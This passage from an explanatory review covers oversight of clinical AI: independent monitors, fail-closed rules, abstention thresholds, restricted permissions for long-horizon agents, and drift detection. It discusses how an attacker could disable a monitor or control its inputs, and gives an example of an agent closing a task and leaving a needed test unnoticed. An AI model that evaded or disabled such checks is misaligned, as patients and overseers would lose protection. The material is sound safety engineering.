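The monitor has to be independent of the model because models are poor at detecting their own faults. *GURU* cites evidence that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty get worse when the data shift away from its training data, which is when staff most need a check. The monitor also needs its own inputs, or one loose finger clip will give both it and the model bad data. An attacker makes this problem worse, as *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) points out in a study of radio networks. Earlier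 safety guarantees for imperfect monitors assumed random errors whose pattern engineers could describe. An attacker who controls the monitor's measurements can choose the errors, and the monitor may then be unable to determine whether to switch.

Keeping the monitor fully independent of the model can reduce performance. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue that simple monitors perform so poorly that they limit the whole system. They let the monitor use the model's outputs, which designers normally forbid, and derive conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds. The same concern applies in hospitals, where a monitor that intervenes unnecessarily moves patients to a worse treatment. But their main example is the self-driving car, and the corresponding proof for a medical device would probably be harder because responses to the same dose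 vary between patients and over time.

Hospitals are also limited in what they can monitor. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, nearly all methods for judging a model's reliability in real time require its training data, internal parameters or intermediate results. Vendors of commercial products rarely provide these. Hospitals can still check a model's inputs and outputs, for example whether a value is missing, a reading has frozen or the number of alerts has doubled overnight.

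A monitor with several checks needs a rule for combining them. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes that an agent may act only if it passes every mandatory check, however good the other results are. For example, an agent that prepares a medication order from an out-of-date medication list must refresh the list and then get a clinician's approval. Zabolotnii compared this rule with a weighted risk score on 174 constructed cases about a coding agent. With the weights and threshold of a published example, the score let through 56 of the 63 failures it should have blocked. After tuning in hindsight, it matched the all-checks rule exactly. On a further set, which another company's AI model wrote without knowledge of the checks, both rules let through 35 of 79 failures. No check covered those 35, so having the right checks matters more than how a monitor combines them.

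### Heartbeats

A monitor also has to detect when a component stops sending messages. One method is a heartbeat, a short message that the component sends at fixed intervals while it is running. If several heartbeats in a row fail to arrive, the monitor treats the component or the connection as failed. A heartbeat shows only that a program is running, so a model that produces nonsense still passes this check.

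Kim, Sun and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for the Safe Interoperability of Medical Devices*, worked out what devices should do when the messages stop. Their example is laser surgery in a patient's airway, where the laser can start a fire if the ventilator is supplying concentrated oxygen. They cite an estimate of about 100 such fires a year in US hospitals, with some 20 serious injuries and one or two deaths. A supervising computer exchanges messages with the laser, the ventilator and an oxygen sensor every 200 milliseconds, and it enforces three rules:

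- The laser may fire only after the oxygen flow has been off for at least half a second.
- The oxygen may flow again only once the laser is off.
- If the patient's blood oxygen falls below a limit, the oxygen must flow.

If the network fails, one device therefore has to stop and another has to start, in the right order. The supervisor prepares for this by sending each device a plan for the coming cycles instead of a single command. Every plan ends in a mode that is safe without a connection, which is "off" for the laser and "open" for the oxygen. A device that stops receiving messages follows its latest plan to the end. The supervisor also discards any new plan that would be dangerous if another device had missed its own new plan. For instance, it will not tell the ventilator to restore oxygen while the laser might still be following an older plan that lets it fire.

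Kim, Sun and colleagues ran a prototype for nine hours, during which the network lost 0.24% of messages. The devices fell back to their disconnected modes once, after losing 11 messages in a row, or roughly two seconds without contact. Shorter plans would interrupt surgery more often, while longer ones would leave devices acting on older information about the patient.

### When the monitor itself fails

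Engineers disagree about whether a system should stop or continue when its monitor fails. Zabolotnii wants it to fail closed, so that a mandatory check with an unknown result blocks the action just as a failed check does. If the required reviewer is unavailable, the agent defers or stops rather than treating the lack of an answer as approval. There is a strong security argument for this rule, because an attacker could otherwise escape every check by disabling the monitor.

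Blocking an action can also injure someone. A ventilator that stopped whenever its monitoring software crashed would be more dangerous than one with no monitor. Monitors crash for ordinary reasons too, and one that fails more often than the model does could cause interruptions more often than it prevents accidents.

A monitor failure is weak evidence that the model is faulty, unless one event disabled both, so *p* in the stopping inequality may hardly change. *F* rises, however, because a fault would now continue until a person noticed it. If *F* rose from 12 to 42 in the first example, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. The lower threshold favours stopping where the fallback is tolerable, but not where the fallback is worse than the fault.

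Designers can resolve much of the disagreement by treating the start of a new treatment differently from the continuation of one already under way. *A Pathophysiological Model-Driven Communication for Dynamic Distributed Medical Best Practice Guidance Systems* (2016) calls a state "open-loop safe" if a patient can remain in it for the whole procedure without further messages. A "transient safe" state, such as treatment with tPA, a drug that dissolves the clot in a stroke but can cause bleeding, is safe only for a limited time. Before entering a new state, the proposed system must store an open-loop safe state that it can fall back to if communication fails.

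Under this approach, an agent whose monitor has failed should place no new orders. A ventilator should keep breathing for the patient at fixed settings and sound an alarm. A tPA infusion should continue for a time clinicians set in advance, then move to the stored state. Zabolotnii's rule is compatible with this because its "defer" option means holding a safe state, but someone has to define that state before the failure.

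### Abstaining on single cases

A system that works well overall can still be unreliable for a particular patient. The model can abstain on that case, which means it gives no answer and passes the case to a person. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for deciding when a model should abstain, called Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic (SA-ROC).

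Clinicians first set the lowest acceptable positive predictive value for ruling a disease in and the lowest acceptable negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, for ruling it out. The software then tries every score in a set of past local cases as a possible cutoff. The rule-in zone starts at the lowest cutoff where patients scoring at or above it meet the positive predictive value target. The rule-out zone ends at the highest cutoff where patients scoring below it meet the negative predictive value target. In the grey zone between them, the model abstains and a person must review the case.

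Kim, Kim and colleagues applied the method to two FDA-cleared products that look for breast cancer, using 1,000 screening mammograms, of which 400 showed cancer. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with cancer above a randomly chosen patient without it. The first product had an AUC of 0.928 and the second 0.882. At targets below 95%, the first product's grey zone shrank faster as the targets fell. But with both targets at 100%, the second product ruled out 290 cases and the first only 167.

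The reversal is possible because the strictest target depends on the worst error. If the rule-out zone must contain no cancers, it has to end at the lowest score the model gave to any patient with cancer. One cancer with a very low score hardly affects the AUC, which averages over all pairs of patients, but it can remove most of the rule-out zone. A hospital that wants software to clear normal scans should therefore compare products at the target it will use.

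The same fact makes the result fragile, since one more underrated cancer in the sample could have reversed it again. Kim, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that cutoffs near 100% rest on very few cases. Although none of the 290 cleared scans had cancer, the true miss rate could still be about 1%, and the uncertainty is greater still because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same scans.

The right cutoffs also depend on the proportion of patients with cancer, which was 40% in this sample, far higher than in ordinary screening. If a rule-in zone has a positive predictive value of 95% at that proportion, the same cutoff gives only 22% when 1% of patients have cancer. A hospital has to set the cutoffs using its own patients and reset them when its mix of patients changes.

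Strict targets also move work to people. The method can search for the best cutoffs after clinicians assign a value to each correct result, each error and each case the model passes to a person. When the researchers treated a missed cancer as unacceptable, the best policy for the first product was to rule out cancer in nobody and send all but the most certain positive cases to a radiologist.

Abstention works better for an unusual patient than for a system-wide fault, because the zones rely on the model's own scores. A model that has drifted or been tampered with can place patients in the wrong zone with high confidence.

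Clinicians sometimes decide worse after an AI abstains than they would have without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, drawn from real patients, and chose treatments for three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one group saw all of the model's predictions, while for the other group the software replaced each wrong prediction with a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

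On the conditions that the model got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the wrong prediction and 55% when the software withheld it. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but the kind of error changed. Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases after an abstention, against 31% without AI, while unnecessary treatment returned to its usual level. Some may have read the abstention as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although all had confirmed beforehand that it was not. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to establish whether the two groups differed.

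An online survey cannot reproduce the pressure of a ward, and these clinicians still saw the model's predictions for other conditions. Even so, a hospital should not assume that staff will perform as they usually do when the model abstains. For sepsis, where undertreatment is the greater danger, the message might say explicitly that the model has not assessed the patient's risk.

### Agents that act over weeks

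A check on each output or action can miss harm that builds up over many steps. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so the patient needs regular blood tests to measure the INR, a number that shows how slowly the blood clots.

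A patient is travelling when an INR test is due. Under a protocol that a clinician has approved, an agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that their last INR was in the target range, and closes the task of contacting them. Each step is defensible, but if the closed task contained the only reminder about the test, nobody may notice that it never took place.

Liu and Liu propose that an agent's permission to act should depend on the patient's recovery margin, the remaining opportunity to correct the course of care. The margin has three parts. Biological reserve is whether the patient's body still allows effective correction. Operational reserve is whether staff can reach, test and treat the patient in time. Epistemic reserve is whether anyone has enough reliable information to see that something is wrong. A good value in one part must not offset a dangerous gap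 in another. The traveller's old INR is a gap in information and doesn't show that the patient is well.

To keep the postponed test from being forgotten, the system records it in a ledger of open obligations, with the required action, a deadline and a responsible person. The entry stays open, even after the agent's task is closed, until someone has matched a result to the patient, reviewed it and arranged any follow-up, or until an authorized person cancels the entry and gives a clinical reason. Another service can take over the obligation only by explicitly accepting it.

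A supervisory service outside the agent's planning process watches the ledger. It has to check the time as well as the agent's actions, because a missed test produces no action to inspect. The agent must not be able to change the service's thresholds, the evidence that it relies on or its own permissions, which can take four states:

| Permission state | What it could mean for the warfarin agent |
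|---|---|
| Delegated execution | It may postpone tests and send messages within the approved protocol |
| Restricted execution | It may contact the patient and track the test, but not postpone it again or change the dose |
| Recommendation only | It may suggest a plan, and a clinician carries it out |
| Human control | A clinician makes the decisions and acts on them |

Suppose that reaching the patient takes two days, testing three and review one. If the test is still unconfirmed six days before the deadline, there is no slack left. A sensible rule would restrict the agent earlier, perhaps eight days before the deadline. Liu and Liu call such a point a reauthorization boundary. It should come well before the recoverability boundary, where the correction is no longer possible. The restriction applies only to the agent, and the patient keeps taking warfarin as prescribed.

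The supervisory service then sends the case to the anticoagulation clinic, with the last verified INR, the current dose and the outstanding test. The takeover is complete only when a clinician has worked out what has happened so far and accepted responsibility for the test, not when someone opens the alert. If no clinician does this within a set time, the case goes to a backup service. Even if the INR improves, the agent regains its permissions only when a clinician grants them again for a stated purpose and period.

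The proposal addresses a weakness of judging agents by whether they finish tasks. Liu and Liu cite a benchmark in which agents completed 93% to 100% of tasks, while the quality of their triage ranged from 32% to 88%. But nobody has tested the framework empirically. Its warfarin indicators have no validated thresholds, and the extra alerts could overload the clinicians on whom it depends. Liu and Liu want future studies to test whether a shrinking margin predicts failures better than existing measures of patient severity and task performance, and whether the framework prevents more failures than existing safeguards without too many alerts. A fair comparison would be a simple overdue-test reminder from the anticoagulation clinic itself, which might catch the same traveller.

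## Drift in patients, practice and equipment

A model can become misleading without any fault or attack, because it stays the same while the patients, their treatment or the equipment changes. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the consensus of an expert group hosted by the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices. The group divides drift into three types and matches the response to the drift's speed, size, cause and impact.

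### Covariate, target and concept drift

Let *X* stand for a model's inputs, such as temperature and blood pressure, and *y* for the outcome it predicts, such as sepsis. *P*(*X*) describes how common each combination of inputs is, *P*(*y*) how common the outcome is, and *P*(*y* | *X*) how likely the outcome is for a patient with given inputs. The subscripts 1 and 2 mark an earlier and a later batch of data.

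- **Covariate drift**, *P*₁(*X*) ≠ *P*₂(*X*), is a change in the inputs. Suppose that a model looks for early Alzheimer's disease in recordings of speech, and that its developers trained it on native English speakers from one region. When doctors use it nationwide, it meets other accents and flags healthy people as impaired. A sensor that slowly loses accuracy also causes covariate drift.
- **Target drift**, *P*₁(*y*) ≠ *P*₂(*y*), is a change in how common the outcome is, as when a pandemic raises the rate of pneumonia.
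- **Concept drift**, *P*₁(*y* | *X*) ≠ *P*₂(*y* | *X*), is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If a new guideline lowers the blood sugar level at which doctors diagnose diabetes, a patient with the same test result may now count as diabetic.

These expressions overlap. If sepsis becomes rarer and nothing else changes, a patient with a given temperature and blood pressure is also less likely to have sepsis, so *P*(*y* | *X*) changes along with *P*(*y*). *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) separates the types more sharply by stating what stays the same in each. Under covariate drift, *P*(*y* | *X*) stays fixed. Under target drift, *P*(*X* | *y*) stays fixed, so sick patients and healthy patients each look as they did before. Under concept drift, *P*(*X*) stays fixed. Real events rarely fit only one type. Covid vaccination, for example, made the disease both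 rarer and less deadly for those who caught it.

### How an unchanged model becomes misleading

Suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the disease becomes rarer. The table shows what happens among 1,000 patients.

| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| True alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 980 |
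| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

At first almost half of the alerts are correct, but later only one in seven is. Sensitivity and specificity have not changed, so testing them would not reveal a problem, but a nurse who has learned to take the alert seriously would be misled. Real sepsis models work under similar conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covered 31,951 hospitalizations, of which 3.3% involved sepsis, and found a positive predictive value of 14.5%.

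The model's risk estimates also become too high. Suppose it was well calibrated when 10% of patients had the disease, and it now gives a patient a risk of 40%, or odds of 40:60 (0.67). The odds of disease among all patients have fallen from 10:90 to 2:98, so they are now 0.18 times what they were. Multiplying 0.67 by 0.18 gives odds of 0.12, so the patient's real risk is about 11%. Multiplying the odds by 0.18 corrects every other estimate too, but only if *P*(*X* | *y*) has stayed fixed.

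Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven acute kidney injury models in which calibration worsened over nine years while discrimination held up.

Covariate drift can cause problems even if every risk estimate remains correct. If a ward admits older patients, more patients will cross the threshold for treatment, and staff will have more alerts to handle. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that the number of people treated can therefore change without any change in the model.

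### A software update in breast screening

Researchers ran a commercial AI product on the mammograms of 55,916 women screened by a Scottish service between 2016 and 2019. The product gives each woman a score between 0 and 1 and recommends calling her back for more tests if the score reaches a threshold. At the vendor's preset threshold, it would have recalled about 48% of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5%. Nobody had evaluated the product on this model of mammography machine before, so the vendor calculated a new threshold from a sample of local scans.

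With the new threshold, the recall rate jumped at four of the five machines, each on a different date. Data stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an update of that machine's own software. The AI would have recalled 8% to 13% of women in a month before the update, and 24% to 39% afterwards. The first human reader of each scan recalled about as many women as before. Rotalinti and colleagues use the case to show that a minor technical change can triple recall rates even when the AI model stays the same.

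The staggered dates make the explanation convincing. If the service had updated every machine on the same day, it would have been much harder to rule out a change in the women who came for screening. The fifth machine, which kept the old software throughout, served as a comparison.

The researchers fixed this by using two thresholds, 0.27 for images from the old software and 0.43 for images from the new. The AI then recalled 13% of women and caught 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 261 for the first human reader. Setting the second threshold was difficult because so few women with cancer had been screened since the update that the researchers had to add scans from 35 more. The AI was reading images from past screening, so its errors affected nobody's care. In live use, the service would have faced a sudden surge in recalls with no obvious cause.

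### The sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

In April 2020, the clinical AI committee at the University of Michigan's hospital decided to stop alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model. The hospital had admitted its first covid patient three to four weeks earlier, and nurses had complained of too many alerts. The committee reasoned that covid had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial infection, but many patients now had a fever because of a virus.

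Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the nurses' impression matched the number of alerts. They compared the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first covid case in each of four health systems, including Michigan's. They counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, at most once per patient per day. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Michigan used a threshold of 6 for inpatients, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

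| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The nurses were right that alerts had increased, but the study did not measure whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the rise. If every patient no longer on the wards had been too healthy to trigger an alert, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day and the share of patients triggering them would have risen to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from patients whose condition had changed, and nobody knows how many of those patients had sepsis.

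The pause was reasonable even if the alerts were accurate. Staff were short of time, and Wong, Cao and colleagues note that many hospitals' procedures for responding to a sepsis alert are designed for bacterial infections and may not suit covid patients. Working without the alerts was also tolerable because staff could recognize sepsis without them.

### Looking for drift before the outcomes arrive

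The Scottish researchers found the update through a jump in recalls, and Michigan relied on its nurses. Finding smaller changes takes a more systematic search. Waiting to compare a model's predictions with outcomes can take too long. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed women for up to 39 months to learn which cancers the first screening had missed. Drift tests therefore compare data that are already available, in four steps.

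The first step is to reduce the inputs to a few numbers. A hospital model may have a hundred inputs, and testing each one separately produces many false alarms and can still miss changes. In an example from *FMMO* (2026), a framework for monitoring models, a test of single variables missed a subtle drift in patients' ages. A common solution is to test the model's own output instead, since it combines the inputs according to how much they matter for the prediction.

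The second step is to choose two windows of time, a reference window from when the model was known to work and a recent one. The third is to measure how far apart they are with a two-sample test, which asks whether both sets of patients could have come from the same population. A popular measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity function, which gives 1 for two identical patients and approaches 0 as they become more different. Then

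*MMD*² = (average similarity within window 1) + (average similarity within window 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the windows)

If nothing has changed, patients resemble those in the other window as much as those in their own, and *MMD*² is close to zero. Suppose every patient in the reference window has a predicted risk of 20%, while in the recent window half have a risk of 0% and half 40%. The average is 20% in both windows, so comparing averages shows no change. If similarity is 1 for identical risks, 0.61 for risks 20 percentage points apart and 0.14 for risks 40 points apart, the average similarity is 1 within the reference window, 0.57 within the recent window and 0.61 between them. *MMD*² is therefore 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35.

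The software still has to test whether such a distance could be due to chance. It can shuffle the patients between the two windows many times and recalculate the distance each time. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

The last step is to set the length of the window and the *p*-value that triggers an alarm. A short window reacts quickly but contains few patients, while a long one dilutes a recent change with older data. A strict threshold misses more drift, and a loose one wastes time on false alarms. A hospital that tests every day for 18 months runs about 550 tests, so even if nothing changes, it should expect 27 or 28 alarms at a threshold of 0.05 and five or six at 0.01.

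These tests cannot detect pure concept drift at any setting. If *P*(*X*) stays fixed, the inputs and the model's output look the same as before, although the output is now wrong, so only outcomes can reveal the change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore treats monitoring as separate hypothesis tests for the three types of drift.

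### Evidence from X-rays and hospital records

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic trial of tests for data drift on medical images. It used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto, taken before and after covid arrived. A model checked the X-rays for 14 abnormalities. Its average AUC hardly changed during the first wave, but a test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the new disease, though with a delay.

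The researchers then created artificial drift by adding more patients of one kind. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase to detect more patients over 65, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The results also depended heavily on sample size. With 500 X-rays, the test never came close to detecting an increase in male patients. It needed a 40% increase and 4,000 X-rays, which a small clinic may need months to take.

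Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor the data as well as the model's performance. But the stable AUC could also mean that the test raised an alarm about a harmless change. One reason to doubt this is that averages can hide worse performance on particular abnormalities. In one experiment, the averaged measures changed by less than 3% while the results for individual abnormalities changed more. A drift alarm is still only a reason to check the model and rarely justifies stopping it.

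Some of the same researchers later studied hospital records. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used data on 143,049 patients from the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Every 24 hours, the model used 91 inputs, such as laboratory tests and imaging reports, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers compared patients by the model's outputs using MMD, a combination that had done best on artificial drift. They used a 14-day rolling window because the average stay was just under two weeks.

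| Change | Did the test detect it? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and more strongly the younger they were |
| Admissions from nursing homes or acute care | Yes |
| Moving a model from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Moving a model from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Number of BNP and D-dimer blood tests at one hospital | Yes |
| More male or more female patients | No |
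| A more sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| Covid, over the pandemic period as a whole | No |
| Covid, in 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

Doctors use BNP to look for heart failure and D-dimer to look for blood clots. The number of these tests changed at the hospital, which is a drift in medical practice. The model then performed much worse for some groups of patients. After the BNP change, its AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases.

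The negative results are harder to interpret. The model worked about equally well for men and women, so there may have been no harmful difference to find. The study does not establish whether the new test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, had no effect on the model or the drift test was too weak to detect one. The covid result shows that the length of the time window matters, because pooling several months hid a change that was visible in two weeks of data, in the same month that Michigan's nurses were complaining.

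Subasri and colleagues also simulated updating the model whenever the test found drift, which worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best results came from updates every 120 days using the previous 60 days of data, with an alarm threshold of 0.01 and 1,000 encounters per test. They expect other hospitals to need different settings.

They report that during the pandemic, updating the model raised its AUC by 0.44 over leaving it unchanged. That gain is hard to believe. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 across the diagnostic groups described. A gain of 0.44 would mean that the unchanged model had fallen to roughly chance level, even though the drift test found no overall shift in that period. The study is evidence that drift-triggered updates help, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

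Other work since 2024 has tried to identify the cause of an alarm. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains that a new scanner and a rise in disease can change a model's outputs in similar ways. Methods that automatically correct for a change of scanner fail if the cause is a rise in disease. The paper proposes a way to tell the two apart and to recognize when both happen together. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated a product used at several hospitals and found that monitoring each site separately detected drift better than pooling their outputs. The improvement was 1.4% to 10.3% on a score that combines missed drift and false alarms.

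Hospitals have been slow to adopt these methods. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019. They found few published reports of practical experience elsewhere. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that monitoring still often depends on informal complaints and occasional audits.

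### Watch, recalibrate, retrain or suspend

When a hospital has found drift, the MHRA group recommends assessing its speed, size, cause and impact. Abrupt drift may develop over days or weeks, and gradual drift over 5 to 10 years. Size can be measured by, for example, the fall in AUC or the number of patients whose treatment would change. Impact includes unfairness to particular groups as well as clinical harm. The group proposes setting a warning threshold and a higher action threshold in advance. It gives no universal numbers, because a screening program can tolerate some extra false positives, while a triage system may be dangerous after a small rise in missed cases.

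The group suggests diagnosing the cause in stages. Staff first check whether the model's performance has fallen, since a fall points to concept drift or severe target drift. They then look for changes in the patients or in measurement quality, and finally for changes in how doctors define or record the outcome. This order helps staff prioritize likely causes but cannot prove which one is responsible.

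The first stage needs outcomes, so staff still waiting for them should begin with the second. A list of recent software updates, new laboratory methods and changed codes takes minutes to read, and in the Scottish case it would have included the cause. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend that teams also review changes before they happen and work out which models each will affect. They regard user complaints, which alerted Michigan to its problem, as a last resort.

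The next table applies the four criteria to examples.

| Drift | Speed and size | Cause | Impact | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients grow slightly older each year | Slow, small | Population | A few more alerts | Watch |
| Mammography software changes the images | Sudden, large | Equipment | Many needless recalls, but the AI still ranks women well | Recalibrate, and ignore its recalls until then |
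| A new guideline redefines sepsis | Sudden, moderate | Definition of the outcome | The model predicts the old condition | Retrain, and warn users meanwhile |
| A new disease fills the wards | Sudden, large | Several at once | Unknown, with overworked staff | Suspend and investigate |

Recalibration leaves the model unchanged but changes how staff or software interpret its scores, by moving the threshold or correcting the risk estimates. It is quick and needs relatively little data, but it can help only if the model still ranks patients well.

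Kelly and colleagues reset the thresholds of Google's mammography AI in a test at 12 sites in London, where the AI ran in the background without affecting care. They had set the original thresholds using data from around 2016, and the test began in late 2023. After two weeks the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers had no long-term outcomes, so they used the recall rate instead and aimed for at most two percentage points above the human rate. The first service reached that target with new thresholds, at 6.7% against 4.7% for the human readers, but the second did not, at 10% against 4.7%.

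The AUC was 0.98 both in the older data and in London, so new thresholds were a sensible remedy. But a normal recall rate does not prove that the AI is recalling the right women. Raising a threshold always risks missing cancers, and the number missed becomes clear only years later. Kelly and colleagues expect new thresholds to be enough for moderate drift, but think large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining.

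Retraining means fitting the model again on newer data. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, point out that drift makes retraining both necessary and difficult. Someone has to work out what changed, collect and label enough new cases, and test the retrained model. Davis and colleagues add that the new cases take time to accumulate and that an update may not restore acceptable performance. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore recommends retraining only after staff have investigated the cause. If the cause is a wrong laboratory code, for instance, they should correct the code, because a model retrained on the faulty data would fail once the code was corrected.

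### Why an older model rarely helps

Returning to an earlier version of a model is the right response to poor performance if the current version is a bad update or someone has tampered with it. If the cause is drift, the earlier version usually performs worse, because its training data resemble today's patients even less.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* illustrates the effect of old training data with a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 would develop sepsis. At a risk threshold of 10%, the model would miss one more of those 11 than it would have in 2008 to 2010, and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89. An older version of a model might help if the old conditions return, for example after an epidemic, but the hospital would have to test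 it on current patients first.

Retraining can also damage a model, for example through catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses what it learned from old data as it learns from new data. Guan and colleagues warn that a model may stop recognizing rare diseases or particular groups of patients. In Toronto, training for longer during each update led to forgetting, and adding more data from community hospitals steadily lowered performance at academic ones. Developers can reduce the problem by mixing old cases into the new training data or by keeping parts of the model fixed. They also need to test the updated model on earlier and rarer cases, because testing only on recent, typical ones would not reveal the loss.

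### When a model changes its own data

Feedback loops create another problem for retraining. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model estimates their risk at 40% and raises an alert, doctors give antibiotics early, and this prevents half of the cases. The records now show 20 cases per 100, so a model retrained on them estimates the risk at 20%, which is correct only if alerts continue to prompt early treatment. If the alert threshold is 25%, the alerts stop, doctors no longer treat these patients early, and 40 of the next 100 develop sepsis.

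I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports on a simulation that used intensive care records and models predicting acute kidney injury and death. The simulation suggested that using a model could impair both its own later performance and that of other models, because they learn from the same patients. A hospital that retrains its kidney model carefully could therefore still damage its mortality model.

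The effect also makes drift harder to diagnose. Rotalinti and colleagues note that a sepsis model can change patients' physiology, doctors' orders and the link between inputs and diagnoses all at once, and that no established method can measure how much each contributes to a fall in performance. An apparent rise in false alarms may mean that the alerts are working, because a patient whose sepsis was prevented looks the same in the records as one who was never at risk. At a minimum, a hospital should record which patients triggered an alert and what treatment followed, because without those records nobody can later distinguish successful treatment from low risk.

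### Approving updates in advance

Changing a threshold or retraining a model may count as modifying a medical device, which can require the regulator's permission. Waiting for permission each time would leave a drifting model in use for longer. A predetermined change control plan avoids this delay because the manufacturer describes future changes and the regulator reviews them together with the device. According to the MHRA group, such a plan contains the specific modifications, the methods for validating them, and a procedure for undoing an update that makes performance worse.

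For the mammography product, a plan might require a review if the AI's recall rate stays more than two points above the human rate for two weeks, or when a machine receives new software. It could let the vendor move the threshold within a stated range but not retrain the model. Before the new threshold takes effect, the vendor would have to show that the AI still catches an agreed share of confirmed cancers in images from the new software. If the AI later failed that standard in use, the vendor would restore the old threshold and the service would ignore the AI's recalls until a better threshold was ready. The Scottish case suggests that the plan should also specify where the images of confirmed cancers will come from, since a single service may see too few cancers after an update.

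Such plans suit recalibration better than they suit models that keep learning during use. Subasri and colleagues observe that regulation does not clearly define which parts of a continually learning system may change after authorization. A plan also covers only changes that someone anticipated. It could cover new software on a mammography machine, but it could hardly have covered the arrival of covid, when Michigan had to decide within weeks, without a measurement of the model's accuracy.

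## Sensor faults and closed-loop devices

A sensor fault is an accidental error in a measurement that reaches the model. It may affect only one patient but can injure that patient within hours, whereas a drifting model tends to do a little harm to many patients over weeks or months. The risk from sensor faults is highest in closed-loop devices, which act on a measurement before anyone has looked at it.

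The table describes the main faults, using the glucose sensor of an automated insulin system as the example. Glucose levels are in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and many people with diabetes try to keep theirs between 70 and 180.

| Fault | What the controller receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Every reading is 60 too low | Gives too little insulin for as long as the patient wears the sensor |
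| Slow loss of accuracy | An error that grows by 1 every hour | Starts with the right doses and gradually gets them wrong |
| Stuck value | 140 for two hours | Responds to 140 while the real level rises or falls |
| Spike | 120, then 290, then 122 | May treat a rise that never happened |
| Dropout | Nothing | Whatever its designers programmed for this case |
| Stale reading | A half-hour-old value marked as new | Reacts too late and may overshoot |
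| Mislabelled reading | Another patient's value, or the wrong unit | Calculates a dose for the wrong person or the wrong level |

In its guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to plan for noise, delay, missing data and loss of calibration. It also notes that a sensor accurate enough for standalone use may not be accurate enough in a closed loop. A person who sees a reading of 290 between two readings near 120 will probably ignore it, but a controller will act on it unless programmed not to.

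### Filling in missing values

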